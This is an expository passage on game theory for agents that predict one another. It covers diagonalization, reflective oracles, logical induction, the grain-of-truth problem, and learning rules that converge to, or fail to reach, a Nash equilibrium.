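In the Damascus case, only Death predicts the other's choice, but in Matching Pennies each player would gain by predicting the other. Row wins if the coins match, and Column wins if they differ. Suppose both players are computer programs with unlimited computing power and no source of randomness, and each can read the other's code. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to write two programs that each contain the other's code.

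If Row tries to predict Column by running Column's code, neither program ever shows a coin, because Column's code starts by running Row's, which starts by running Column's, and so on. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues compare this to a scene in *The Princess Bride* where a man tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by reasoning about what the poisoner expects him to think (*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, 2024).

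A limit on the depth of simulation would end the loop. Suppose a program at depth 0 shows heads, and a program at any greater depth simulates its opponent at one level less and responds to the result. At depth 1, Column predicts heads and shows tails. At depth 2, Row simulates Column at depth 1, correctly predicts tails and shows tails. Row wins, but Column's prediction was wrong. A program simulates its opponent faithfully only if the opponent runs exactly one level below it, which can't be true of both programs.

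No cleverer method can make both predictions correct. Neither program randomises, so each definitely shows either heads or tails. If the coins match, Column did not predict Row correctly, because with a correct prediction it would have shown the other side. If they differ, Row did not predict Column correctly, for the same reason. One program can still predict the other. If Column always shows heads without reading Row's code, Row can run Column's code and win every round.

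In a 1987 passage that Fallenstein and colleagues quote, the game theorist Ken Binmore concluded from this problem that perfect rationality is, in one sense, an unattainable ideal. He imagines machines that exchange complete descriptions of themselves before they play. A perfectly rational machine should presumably be able to predict the others perfectly, since it knows every detail of their design. Binmore writes that a machine could do this as a spectator, but not if it must "simultaneously participate in the action of the game".

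Unlike in the number game, where no choice was best, each player here has a best response to whatever the other does, but they can't both find theirs by prediction. Binmore's conclusion also depends on counting perfect prediction as part of rationality. A player with a fair coin can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 without predicting anything.

In other games, reading each other's code can help both players. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Consider a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies will cooperate, and if one player switched to a program that always defects, both would defect. The copies avoid the endless loop because they only compare text, but a single extra space in one copy would make both defect. *Embedded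 Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a long series of works on cooperation between players who can read each other's code. Such cooperation can't help in Matching Pennies, because anything one player gains, the other loses.

### The halting problem

Diagonalization means defeating a predictor by building something that consults the prediction about itself and does the opposite. Alan Turing's 1936 proof about the halting problem is the best-known example. The problem is to determine, for any program, whether it will eventually halt or run forever. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case:

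1. Suppose a program H could. Given any program's code, H outputs "halts" or "runs forever", and it is always right.
2. Write a program D that runs H on D's own code.
3. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D halts.
4. H is wrong about D either way, so no such H exists.

The name comes from picturing the proof as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's code. Each cell records whether the row's program halts on the column's code, so the diagonal records whether each program halts on its own code. A program that did the opposite of every entry on the diagonal would differ from each row in at least one cell. Since the table contains every program, no such program can exist.

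A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly determines whether any ordinary program halts. It involves no contradiction, because ordinary programs can't consult it. If only Row has one, Row can use it to predict Column. Row writes a program that runs Column's code and halts only if Column shows heads, then uses the oracle to check whether that program halts.

But if Column also has a halting oracle, Column is no longer an ordinary program, and Row's oracle works only on ordinary programs. A stronger oracle could handle programs that consult the first oracle, but not programs that consult the stronger oracle itself. As with limited simulation, each level can predict only the levels below it, so two equally powerful players can't predict each other.

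This also limits AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. AIXI treats its environment as an arbitrary computer program, but no program can compute what AIXI does. As MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* explains, AIXI therefore can't accurately model a game against another AIXI. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley.)

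### An oracle that may answer at random

Fallenstein and colleagues devised a different imaginary device, the reflective oracle, which can answer questions about programs that consult it. Every question has the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?" M can toss coins and query the same oracle. If M is certain to halt and output either 0 or 1, the oracle must follow these rules:

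| Probability that M outputs 1 | Oracle's answer |
|---|---|
| Greater than p | Always yes |
| Less than p | Always no |
| Exactly p | Yes or no, with any probabilities |

If "yes" means "at least p" and "no" means "at most p", both answers are true when the probability is exactly p. The oracle therefore never gives a false answer, even when it answers at random.

Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, and then does the opposite. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x:

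- If 1 − x were greater than 0.5, the oracle would have to answer yes every time. Then x would be 1, and the program would never output 1.
- If 1 − x were less than 0.5, the oracle would have to answer no every time. Then x would be 0, and the program would always output 1.
- If 1 − x is exactly 0.5, the oracle can answer as it likes, including yes half the time, which makes x equal 0.5 as required.

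Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question by tossing a fair coin.

The probabilities need not be equal. Suppose a second program also queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5. If the answer is yes, it outputs 1 with probability 0.3. If the answer is no, it always outputs 1. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3x + (1 − x) = 1 − 0.7x:

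| Oracle's probability of yes | Program's probability of outputting 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Always yes |
| 1/2 | 0.65 | Always yes |
| 5/7 | 0.5 | Either |
| 1 | 0.3 | Always no |

Only the third row is consistent, so the oracle must answer yes with probability 5/7. That is the probability of yes at which the program outputs 1 exactly half the time. A mixed strategy works in much the same way, since one player's probabilities are the ones that make the other player indifferent.

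A self-defying program makes the oracle randomise at only one threshold. If another program queries whether the self-defying program outputs 1 with probability greater than 0.49, the oracle always answers yes, and at 0.51 it always answers no. By narrowing the range with further queries, any program can determine this probability to any precision.

Asking the oracle repeatedly doesn't make it inconsistent either. A program could ask the question about itself 1,001 times and output 0 if most of the answers were yes, and 1 otherwise. If each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, the majority is too, so the program outputs 1 half the time and the oracle's answers are still consistent.

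### Why such an oracle exists

These programs only query the oracle about themselves, but a reflective oracle has to answer correctly about every program at once, including programs that query it about one another. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists. Their proof resembles Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium:

1. Make a list containing a probability of "yes" for every question and a probability of outputting 1 for every program. The first guesses can be arbitrary.
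2. Revise the answers. If a program's listed probability is above the question's threshold, change the probability of "yes" to 1, and if it is below, change it to 0. If the two are equal, any probability from 0 to 1 is allowed.
3. Revise the programs by one step of computation. If a program's first step is to toss a coin, its new probability is the average of the listed probabilities for the two ways it could continue. If its first step is to query the oracle, weight the average by the listed probability of "yes".
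4. Find a list that is one of its own permitted revisions. The answers on this list match what the programs do, so they describe a reflective oracle.

Step 2 can allow many revisions, so the proof needs a theorem like Kakutani's, which covers functions that return sets. When the probabilities are equal, any mix of "yes" and "no" is allowed, from "always yes" to "always no". Without this freedom, the self-defying program would have no consistent answer. The list is infinitely long because there are infinitely many programs, so Fallenstein and colleagues use the mathematician Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem, which covers such cases.

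They also prove a slightly stronger result. Even if we fix the oracle's answers to some questions arbitrarily in advance, there is still an oracle that gives those answers and follows the rules for all other questions.

### An agent built from one query

With a reflective oracle, an agent can follow CDT by making a single query. Suppose the agent can take action 0 or action 1, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Let u₀ and u₁ be the utilities that result from the two actions. Fallenstein and colleagues define a comparison program that outputs 1 with probability

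(u₁ − u₀ + 1) / 2

The comparison program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half if action 1 is better, less than one half if action 0 is better, and exactly one half if they tie. The agent queries the oracle about whether this probability is greater than one half, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. If the results of the actions are uncertain, the comparison program samples them at random, and the formula for the probability uses expected utilities.

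In Fallenstein and colleagues' example, action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15. If these amounts have utilities of 1 and 0.75, the comparison program outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers no, and the agent takes the $20. With more than two actions, the agent compares the first two, then the better one with the third, and so on.

The agent follows CDT because the comparison program changes the agent's action and leaves the rest of the environment, including any predictions about the agent, as it is. The environment can contain other agents of the same kind without causing an endless loop, because each agent makes one query and acts on the answer without running another agent's code.

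In Matching Pennies, let heads be action 1, a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. If Column shows heads with probability q, heads is worth q to Row and tails is worth 1 − q, so Row's comparison program outputs 1 with probability q. If Row shows heads with probability p, Column's comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − p. Row therefore tends to copy Column, while Column tends to do the opposite of Row. Together they behave like the self-defying program, and the oracle is consistent only if it answers yes to each half the time. In the uneven version, where Row wins 2 if both coins show heads, it must answer yes to each with probability 2/5.

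Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If every player in a game is an agent of this kind, their probabilities of choosing each action form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their queries satisfy its rules. Every reflective oracle therefore produces an equilibrium, and every equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle.

The connection also works in reverse, because an ordinary game can determine how an oracle should answer. Take a single question about a program that makes only that query. Fallenstein and colleagues' construction uses three players, each of whom chooses yes or no:

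- The main player's probability of choosing yes will be the oracle's probability of answering yes. Choosing no pays the threshold p. Choosing yes pays the probability that the program outputs 1, using the copy's choice as the oracle's answer.
- The copy wins by making the same choice as the third player.
- The third player wins by making the same choice as the main player when the copy makes the other one.

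If the copy chose yes more often than the main player, the third player would do best to choose no. The copy would then always choose no, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning rules out the copy choosing yes less often, so in equilibrium the two choose yes equally often. For the program that outputs 1 with probability 0.3 after a yes, the main player mixes only if 1 − 0.7x = 0.5, which again gives x = 5/7.

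The copy is needed because the main player's own choice must not affect the payoff for choosing yes. If that choice served as the oracle's answer for the self-defying program, the player would get 0 for yes and 0.5 for no, so it would always choose no. That answer would be wrong, because the program would then always output 1.

These results provide a foundation for game theory in which players are ordinary parts of their environment. Game theory normally specifies the players separately from their environment and assumes they can randomise. Here they are programs like any other, and they randomise only because the oracle does. But the results don't explain how real players would come to have consistent expectations about each other, since the oracle is defined to be consistent.

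### Approaching the oracle by guesswork

The existence proof does not describe a way to build a reflective oracle. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, give an algorithm that approaches one:

1. Put all possible questions in a numbered list.
2. At stage k, guess the oracle's probability of "yes" for the first k questions, rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ.
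3. Run the programs in those questions for at most k steps, using the guesses as the oracle's answers. Reject the guesses if what the programs do contradicts them.
4. If the guesses pass, go on to stage k + 1, which adds a question and makes the earlier guesses more precise. If no set of guesses passes at that stage, go back and change an earlier one.

For example, the guess "always yes" for the self-defying program passes only until the algorithm has run the program long enough for it to output 0. There are finitely many sets of guesses at each stage, so the algorithm can go back to any stage only finitely many times. The guesses for each question therefore approach a limit, and together the limits form a reflective oracle. Computer scientists call such an oracle limit-computable. The algorithm gets arbitrarily close to each answer, but in general nobody can tell how close it is at a given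 time.

Leike and colleagues use this result to show that reflective oracles can't serve as halting oracles. Suppose a program could use any reflective oracle to solve the halting problem. It could then calculate, in finite time, roughly how often their oracle answers yes to a question about the program, and do the opposite. Its output would not be random, because it calculates the frequency instead of querying the oracle. The oracle would have to give a definite answer, and the program would make that answer false.

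The 2016 version also covers programs that may never halt. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for thresholds below 0.3 and no for thresholds above 0.5, but the rules don't determine its answers in between. In effect, the oracle arbitrarily divides the remaining 0.2 probability between outputs 0 and 1. According to Wyeth and colleagues, not every reflective oracle is limit-computable.

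Meulemans and colleagues propose a variant that avoids this arbitrary division. Their oracle answers questions about the forecasts of a single all-purpose predictor, rather than about any program, and this predictor takes account of programs that consult the oracle. In return, a program must set a limit on its queries for each digit of its output before making them. The predictor starts with a probability for each program that might describe its world. Meulemans and colleagues leave open whether more than one such predictor could fit the same starting probabilities.

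### What a reflective oracle takes for granted

Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself and follows the answer, outputting 1 after a yes and 0 after a no. If x is the probability of "yes", the program outputs 1 with probability x. For a threshold of 0.5, *a correlated analogue of reflective oracles* points out that the rules allow x to be 0, 0.5 or 1. Which value applies depends on the oracle.

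The two drivers who must choose a side of the road are in the same position. Each driver's comparison program indicates the side the other is more likely to take, so there are three consistent sets of answers, one for each equilibrium. The oracle determines which equilibrium they play, but nothing in the drivers' reasoning favours left over right, so the oracle does not solve the problem of how players should choose between equilibria.

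This is why all the players must use the same oracle. If one driver consults an oracle under which everyone keeps left and the other consults one under which everyone keeps right, they will block each other's way. Each oracle is correct about the drivers who consult it but wrong about the pair. Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and say it is "hard to see" how to justify it. They consider the assumption more reasonable for one agent's beliefs about itself and its surroundings, and perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

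A small change to a program can also force a large change in the oracle's answers. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.6 after a yes and 0.4 after a no, and its query is whether its probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5. The oracle could consistently follow either of two policies, "always yes" or "always no". If a programmer lowers both probabilities by 0.2, only "always no" is consistent, and if they raise both by 0.2, only "always yes" is. If the programmer gradually raises the probabilities from the lower pair to the higher pair, the oracle's answers have to jump at some point.

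Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the oracle answers each query independently, even when the question is the same. In Matching Pennies, Column could submit Row's question, but would get a fresh random answer that matches Row's only half the time. If the oracle drew one answer to each question and gave it to everyone, Column could find out what Row was about to do and win every round, even though Row's comparison program would still rate heads and tails equally.

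Death in Damascus shows what this assumption excludes. Suppose the man is an agent of this kind, and Death predicts him by submitting the same question to the same oracle. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability x, so does Death. If survival is worth 1 and dying is worth 0, Aleppo is worth 1 − x to the man and Damascus is worth x, so his comparison program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. The oracle must therefore send him to Aleppo half the time. Because Death gets a separate random answer, the man survives half the time.

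Schwarz's more powerful Death foresees how the man's indecision will end. To do this, Death would have to see the same random answer as the man, which a reflective oracle does not allow. A reflective oracle therefore resolves Death in Damascus only if the predictor knows only the man's probabilities.

*A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* drops the assumption of independence. Its oracle draws the answers to all questions together, so one answer can carry information about another, and each answer must be correct given whatever it reveals about the rest. These oracles correspond to correlated equilibria, whereas ordinary reflective oracles correspond to Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal can coordinate the players, as the random draw of numbers did for visitors to the bar. The oracle could, for example, send both drivers left half the time and both right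 half the time.

But this version excludes the self-defying program, because it does not let a program's question depend on how likely each answer to that question is. Without this rule, the answer "yes" would reveal that the program was certain to output 0, and "no" that it was certain to output 1. Either answer would be wrong once given, and randomising between them would not help. The man in Damascus faces the same problem if Death can foresee how his indecision will end.

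### A sentence about its own price

Diagonalization rules out a program that predicts every other program correctly, but a program can still predict well. *Logical Induction* (2016) describes algorithms called logical inductors, which assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them at each step. Unlike a reflective oracle, a logical inductor is an ordinary program, although a very slow one.

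The inductor works like a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, and its price is the probability the inductor assigns to the statement. The traders are efficient programs, and the inductor sets prices so that none of them can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. If the inductor kept making a mistake that an efficient program could detect, a trader could make unlimited profits from it, so the inductor must eventually stop making such mistakes.

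A logical inductor can't solve the halting problem, but it learns a lot about halting. Suppose an efficient method generates one program per day, and all of them eventually halt. The inductor learns to give a probability close to 1, by day n, that the program for day n halts, even if the program would take far longer than that to run. If none of the programs ever halts, the inductor may never become certain of this, but it learns to expect that they won't halt within any length of time that a program could calculate.

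The inductor can also price statements about their own prices. Suppose the statement for day n is "On day n, the price of this statement will be below 80 cents." If the price is 70 cents, the statement is true and a share is worth $1, so traders can profit by buying. If the price is 90 cents, the statement is false and a share is worth nothing, so they can profit by selling. *Logical Induction* proves that the price converges to 80 cents as n increases.

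The reflective oracle gives the same number. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.8, and outputs 1 only if the answer is no. The oracle is consistent only if it answers yes with probability 0.2, so the program outputs 1 with probability 0.8.

But the oracle's answer is uncertain because it is random, whereas the uncertainty here comes from limited computing power. Each day's price is the result of a definite calculation, so the statement about it is either true or false. On most days, but not all, the price ends up a tiny amount below 80 cents. The proportion of true statements so far keeps returning to about 80%, and no efficient trader can find a pattern that beats the price. Anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price afterwards and check whether that day's statement was true.

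Traders can't take advantage of this in time, because the amount they buy or sell must change continuously with the price. For example, a trader can't buy a whole share at just under 80 cents and sell one at exactly 80. Like the reflective oracle's independent answers, this restriction prevents anyone from reacting to exactly how things turn out.

*Logical Induction* compares this to a question from a friend who has a precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that, at 10 o'clock tomorrow, your confidence in this same claim will be below 80%. If you become sure the claim is true, your confidence is above 80%, which makes the claim false. If you become sure it is false, your confidence is below 80%, which makes it true. Your confidence ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it below that number.

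The inductor's beliefs about its own beliefs are otherwise accurate in the long run. When a price is clearly inside or outside a given range, the inductor learns to be nearly certain which is the case. The theorem does not cover prices very close to either end of the range, where the price of the self-referring statement stays.

These guarantees don't apply to any particular day. If someone set every price on day 23 to zero, the algorithm would still be a logical inductor, but that day's self-referring statement would be true despite its price of zero.

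## Players who learn about each other

Players who share a reflective oracle have consistent expectations about each other from the start. Players without one might still reach an equilibrium by playing the same game repeatedly and learning from the results. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, describe this as a common defence of Nash equilibrium. Whether players do reach one depends on how they learn and what they initially believe.

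### A grain of truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that one kind of learner does reach an equilibrium in repeated games. Each player starts with probabilities for the strategies the others might be using, and updates them by Bayes' rule after every round. The player always chooses a best response to its current beliefs, giving later rounds less weight than earlier ones. Players know their own payoffs and see every action, but don't need to know anyone else's payoffs.

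The theorem has one demanding condition, the grain of truth: each player's starting beliefs must give some positive probability to what the other players really do. Meulemans and colleagues explain why this is enough:

1. Bayesian beliefs that contain a grain of truth become accurate. As the game goes on, each player's predictions of all future play approach the true probabilities.
2. Each player is then choosing a best response to nearly correct predictions.
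3. Players can still be wrong about what would follow an action that nobody takes. But in a repeated game of this kind, some approximate Nash equilibrium would produce almost the same play.

The grain of truth can be very small. If a player gives the truth a probability of one in 1,000, its total expected prediction error is at most about 10 bits, however long the game lasts. One bit is the error from giving an event half its true probability.

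A player without a grain of truth may never learn how its opponent plays. Suppose Row in Matching Pennies is sure that Column tosses the same coin every round, and is unsure only about the coin's bias. If Column alternates between heads and tails, Row will become more and more confident that the coin is fair, and will never notice the pattern that would let it win every round.

A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows how the condition can hold. Suppose that in each round, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Each player believes that the other follows a "grim trigger" strategy, in which a player cooperates until some planned round, which may never come, or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever.

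The best response to these beliefs is to cooperate until the other player seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever. For example, suppose each round counts for 90% as much as the one before, and the opponent will either defect now or cooperate for as long as the player does. If the opponent defects now, defecting is worth 10 to the player and continuing to cooperate is worth 9. If the opponent cooperates, defecting is worth 12 and continuing to cooperate is worth 20. Cooperating is better unless the player is more than 8/9 sure that the opponent will defect now.

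This best response is itself a grim trigger strategy, so each player does something the other considered possible. Leike and colleagues note that such players either both cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on.

The example no longer works if the players also consider tit-for-tat possible, a strategy that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last action. A player who thinks the opponent might be using tit-for-tat may want to cooperate just after the opponent has retaliated, to see whether cooperation can resume. Neither tit-for-tat nor any grim trigger strategy does this, so the best response is no longer among the strategies that the players consider possible.

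### Why the condition is hard to meet

Adding the missing best response to the list may not solve the problem, because once Column's beliefs include Row's new strategy, Column's best response may change to one that Row's beliefs exclude. Adding that one changes Row's best response, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues point out that the players need a set of strategies that already contains the best responses to beliefs about that set, which makes it a kind of fixed point. Finding a large set like this is the grain-of-truth problem.

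The set of all strategies contains every best response, but it is too big for every strategy in it to have positive probability. A game that goes on forever has uncountably many strategies. Only countably many can have positive probability, because at most ten can each have a probability of at least a tenth, at most a hundred can each have at least a hundredth, and so on.

Nachbar published impossibility results in 1997 and 2005 which suggested that no good set exists. They apply to repeated games like Matching Pennies, where no action is always at least as good as the others and a player does worse by having to commit to an action first. Wyeth and colleagues list four properties that a set of strategies can't have together in such games:

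- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the set includes simple variations on its members, such as a strategy that swaps heads and tails.
- **Purity:** for every strategy that randomises, the set includes a deterministic one that takes only actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency:** each player always has an epsilon-best response in the set.

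Matching Pennies shows why these conditions conflict. Suppose the set contains a good response for Row. By purity, it also contains a deterministic version of that response. By symmetry, it contains a strategy for Column that predicts Row's deterministic move after any history and plays the other side. Column then wins every round, but if Row had learned to predict Column, a good response would win nearly every round. This is the diagonalization argument again, with a learner in place of the predictor.

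In 2001 Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a similar problem without assuming anything about purity. They changed the payoffs by small random amounts from a continuous range. In Matching Pennies, a rational player randomises only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to it, and after the change the chance of an exact tie is zero. Both players therefore act deterministically. If they learned to predict each other, the one who was losing would switch, so they can't both be rational and learn to do so.

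In Harsanyi's purification, small random changes to the payoffs leave each player uncertain about the other, but in Foster and Young's game the players have unlimited time to learn each other's habits.

### A set that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues solved the grain-of-truth problem with reflective oracles, and Wyeth and colleagues later extended and corrected the solution. Their set contains every strategy that a program can carry out if it can toss coins and query a shared reflective oracle. This includes all ordinary computable strategies. A best response also belongs to the set, because a program in it can construct one:

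1. List all such programs and give each a positive prior probability. Some may run forever without choosing an action, but the oracle's answers fill in the missing probability, so every program on the list defines a complete strategy.
2. Combine the programs' predictions into one forecast, weighted by their probabilities. A program with the oracle can do this too, so the forecast is itself in the set.
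3. Estimate how much each action is worth against this forecast. Distant rewards count for little, so looking far enough ahead gives any desired precision.
4. Compare the actions with one oracle query, as the agents built by Fallenstein and colleagues do.

Estimates alone would not be enough for the last step. If two actions are worth exactly the same, a program that keeps calculating further digits will never find a difference or establish that there is none. The oracle still gives an answer in this case, possibly at random.

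Nachbar's result therefore does not apply to the set, because the set lacks purity. A deterministic best response always exists, but usually no program in the set can carry it out. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy in the set that has no deterministic counterpart. In round t, it asks the oracle what program number t on the list would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic program has a number on the list, and in the round with that number, the strategy never takes the same action as the program.

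Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply either, because it needs payoffs to vary over a continuous range, and programs can compute only countably many payoffs. The oracle can also make heads and tails tie, because the probabilities it fills in affect the exact values of the actions.

For games that the players know, Wyeth and colleagues prove what Kalai and Lehrer wanted. In any computable repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over this set will almost surely come to play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, if they care little about future rounds, each will end up choosing heads about half the time. Leike and colleagues had suggested that this would follow from their construction, but did not prove it. They also thought the players had to know that the others were Bayesian, but this is unnecessary.

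Players don't need to start at an equilibrium for this to work, and Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason why they should. For example, someone whose opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock might sensibly choose paper. However, the result requires all players to use the same oracle, which already coordinates them to some extent before they have seen each other play. The theorem also sets no limit on how long they will take to learn.

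### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues show this with two players who don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies. Row keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, while Column always shows heads, so Row wins two-thirds of the time and Column one-third. Either could win every round by changing its pattern. But each believes that any deviation will probably bring a reward of zero forever, so neither deviates and neither discovers that this belief is false.

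Both players follow Bayes' rule, choose best responses to their beliefs, and give the truth some probability. If they knew the game, they could calculate the payoff from each combination of actions. Here they can learn a combination's payoff only by trying it, and their beliefs make that look like a very bad choice.

Thompson sampling avoids this trap. A player who uses it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. Row will eventually pick the hypothesis that showing heads every time is safe, try it, and find that it wins. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players learn this way, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing an epsilon-best response approaches 1. The players don't need to know at first that there are other players.

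But Thompson sampling makes players take risks that seem unwise given their own beliefs, and sometimes those beliefs are right. The guarantee only compares a player with the best it could do from its present position, so a player that tries a lever that does end all rewards counts as playing optimally afterwards, because nothing it could do would help. Players may also be wrong about how others would respond in situations that never arise, so the equilibrium they approach can depend on threats that nobody would carry out.

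### Agents that predict themselves

The learners described so far have beliefs about other players but treat their own actions as free choices that give no evidence of what the others will do. The agents that Meulemans and colleagues describe also predict their own actions. Each hypothesis such an agent considers, called a "universe", covers both the agent and its surroundings. When the agent considers an action, it updates its beliefs about which universe it is in, including what the other agents there are like, so it follows EDT. Meulemans and colleagues chose this approach partly because it allows new forms of cooperation and partly because current AI models also predict by estimating which things usually occur together.

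In one of their examples, two identical agents play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and care only about the current round, so they have no reason to fear retaliation. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Let p be the probability an agent assigns to the other being a copy. Choosing to cooperate raises the agent's probability that the other will cooperate by p. With the payoffs above, the other's cooperation raises the agent's payoff by 2 whatever the agent does, and the agent's own cooperation lowers its payoff by 1. The agent therefore cooperates if 2p is more than 1, which means that it thinks the other is probably a copy.

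Suppose each agent starts with p = 0.1, so the odds that the other is a copy are 1 to 9, and that an unrelated opponent would defect half the time. Both agents defect in the first round. A copy would certainly have done the same, so the odds double to 2 to 9. After four rounds they are 16 to 9, and both agents cooperate from the fifth round on.

The agents may also never start cooperating. If a fifth of unrelated opponents would always defect, a long record of joint defection can raise the odds that the opponent is an exact copy to at most 5 to 9, and the agents defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues favour priors that make cooperation more likely, because a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as long to describe as one with two different agents. An opponent could exploit this by imitating the agent and then defecting once the agent cooperates. This would work only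 once, because a single mismatch proves that the opponent isn't an exact copy.

Mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium here, because either agent would gain 1 by defecting while the other kept cooperating. It is not a correlated equilibrium either, because an agent considering whether to ignore the shared signal still assumes the other will obey it. In what Meulemans and colleagues call an embedded equilibrium, the agent instead considers what the others would probably be doing if it acted differently.

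Agents who always cooperate never see what happens when they defect. Meulemans and colleagues therefore imagine that the agents defect very rarely. Each agent should cooperate if they always defect together, but if they defect independently, each should defect, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Agents who agree about everything they have seen could therefore still disagree about whether to cooperate. In an embedded equilibrium, the probabilities that settle this question come from outside the agents, for example from a designer who knows that they are copies, whereas in a "subjective" embedded equilibrium they come from each agent's own beliefs.

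These agents provably approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in repeated games if their beliefs contain a grain of truth, the condition Kalai and Lehrer also used. Meulemans and colleagues construct such beliefs with the predictor they developed as an alternative to reflective oracles. If an agent's beliefs about itself and about others are independent, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, as in the old theory.

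### Simple learning rules

All these learners consider every program that an opponent might be running, which no real player could do. The oldest simple alternative is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. Each player assumes that the opponent will choose each action as often as it has in the past, and plays a best response to those frequencies.

In Matching Pennies, the frequencies of heads and tails approach one half. Suppose both players start with heads and change only when the other action looks strictly better. Column switches to tails after one round, and Row follows two rounds later. The pairs of choices after that last 4 rounds, then 6, 8, 10 and so on. Each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so it makes up a shrinking share of all the rounds played, and the averages settle down. But the play is completely predictable, so an opponent who knew the rule could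 win every round.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that in other games even the frequencies need not settle. In a version of his example, each player picks 1, 2 or 3. Row wins a point if the numbers match. Column wins a point if its number follows Row's, with 1 following 3. Otherwise neither player wins a point. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time.

If both start with 1 and use fictitious play, Column moves to 2, Row follows, Column moves to 3, and so on around the circle. The first runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19, 29 and 44 rounds. Each run is eventually about one and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest run always makes up a large part of the record, and the frequencies keep swinging instead of settling at one third.

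The economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell studied whether "uncoupled" rules could avoid such failures. Under these rules, players respond to their own payoffs and to what others do, but not to the others' payoffs. In 2003 they proved that no rule in a broad class of uncoupled rules leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A player who can't see the others' payoffs has to respond the same way to games that look the same to it, even if those games have different equilibria.

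Randomness can help players reach an equilibrium. Suppose the two drivers on the narrow road start on sides that block each other, and each always chooses the side that would have worked last time. Both switch and block each other again, forever. If each instead tosses a coin after a failure and repeats a side that worked, they have an even chance of success in each new round, and once they succeed they stay where they are. Hart and Mas-Colell showed in 2006 that a random uncoupled rule can reach approximate equilibria in general, though very simple rules can't guarantee reaching a pure equilibrium wherever one exists. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), when there are enough players, a simple rule can reach a pure equilibrium in all but a tiny fraction of the games that have one, leaving aside games with ties in the payoffs.

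In a 2023 paper, Milionis and colleagues proved a more general impossibility theorem. It covers any rule that moves the players continuously from their current mixed strategies to new ones without randomness or memory, even if the rule uses everyone's payoffs. They found a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop, and showed that no such rule can draw all starting points to that loop in a stable way. The reason is similar to why nobody can pull a rubber sheet onto its own rim without tearing it, which is that the rim has a hole and the sheet doesn't.

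A small change to the payoffs destroys the loop. To show that the result doesn't depend on exact payoffs, Milionis and colleagues proved a version for approximate equilibria that also holds for games close to the original. With payoffs between 0 and 1, every such rule fails on these games, even if a shortfall of up to about 0.09 from the best available payoff is allowed.

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, point out that the exact theorem relies on a strict definition of convergence. Under a looser definition, a rule that picks an equilibrium in advance and moves every player straight towards it works in every game. This isn't learning in the usual sense, because the rule requires knowing the equilibrium first. They prove that computing even one step of this rule is as hard as finding an equilibrium, a problem for which computer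 scientists know no efficient method.

Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same obstacle affects every rule that always converges, so that if each step were easy to compute, there would also be an efficient way to find equilibria. This is surprising because the rule could take an enormous number of steps. They prove the conjecture only for certain kinds of rule, and show that the usual methods of proof are unlikely to settle the general case.

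These results don't contradict the theorems about Bayesian learners, because a Bayesian player remembers the whole history, a player using Thompson sampling makes random choices, and both need an oracle that no program can fully compute.

### Averages, cycles and cooperation

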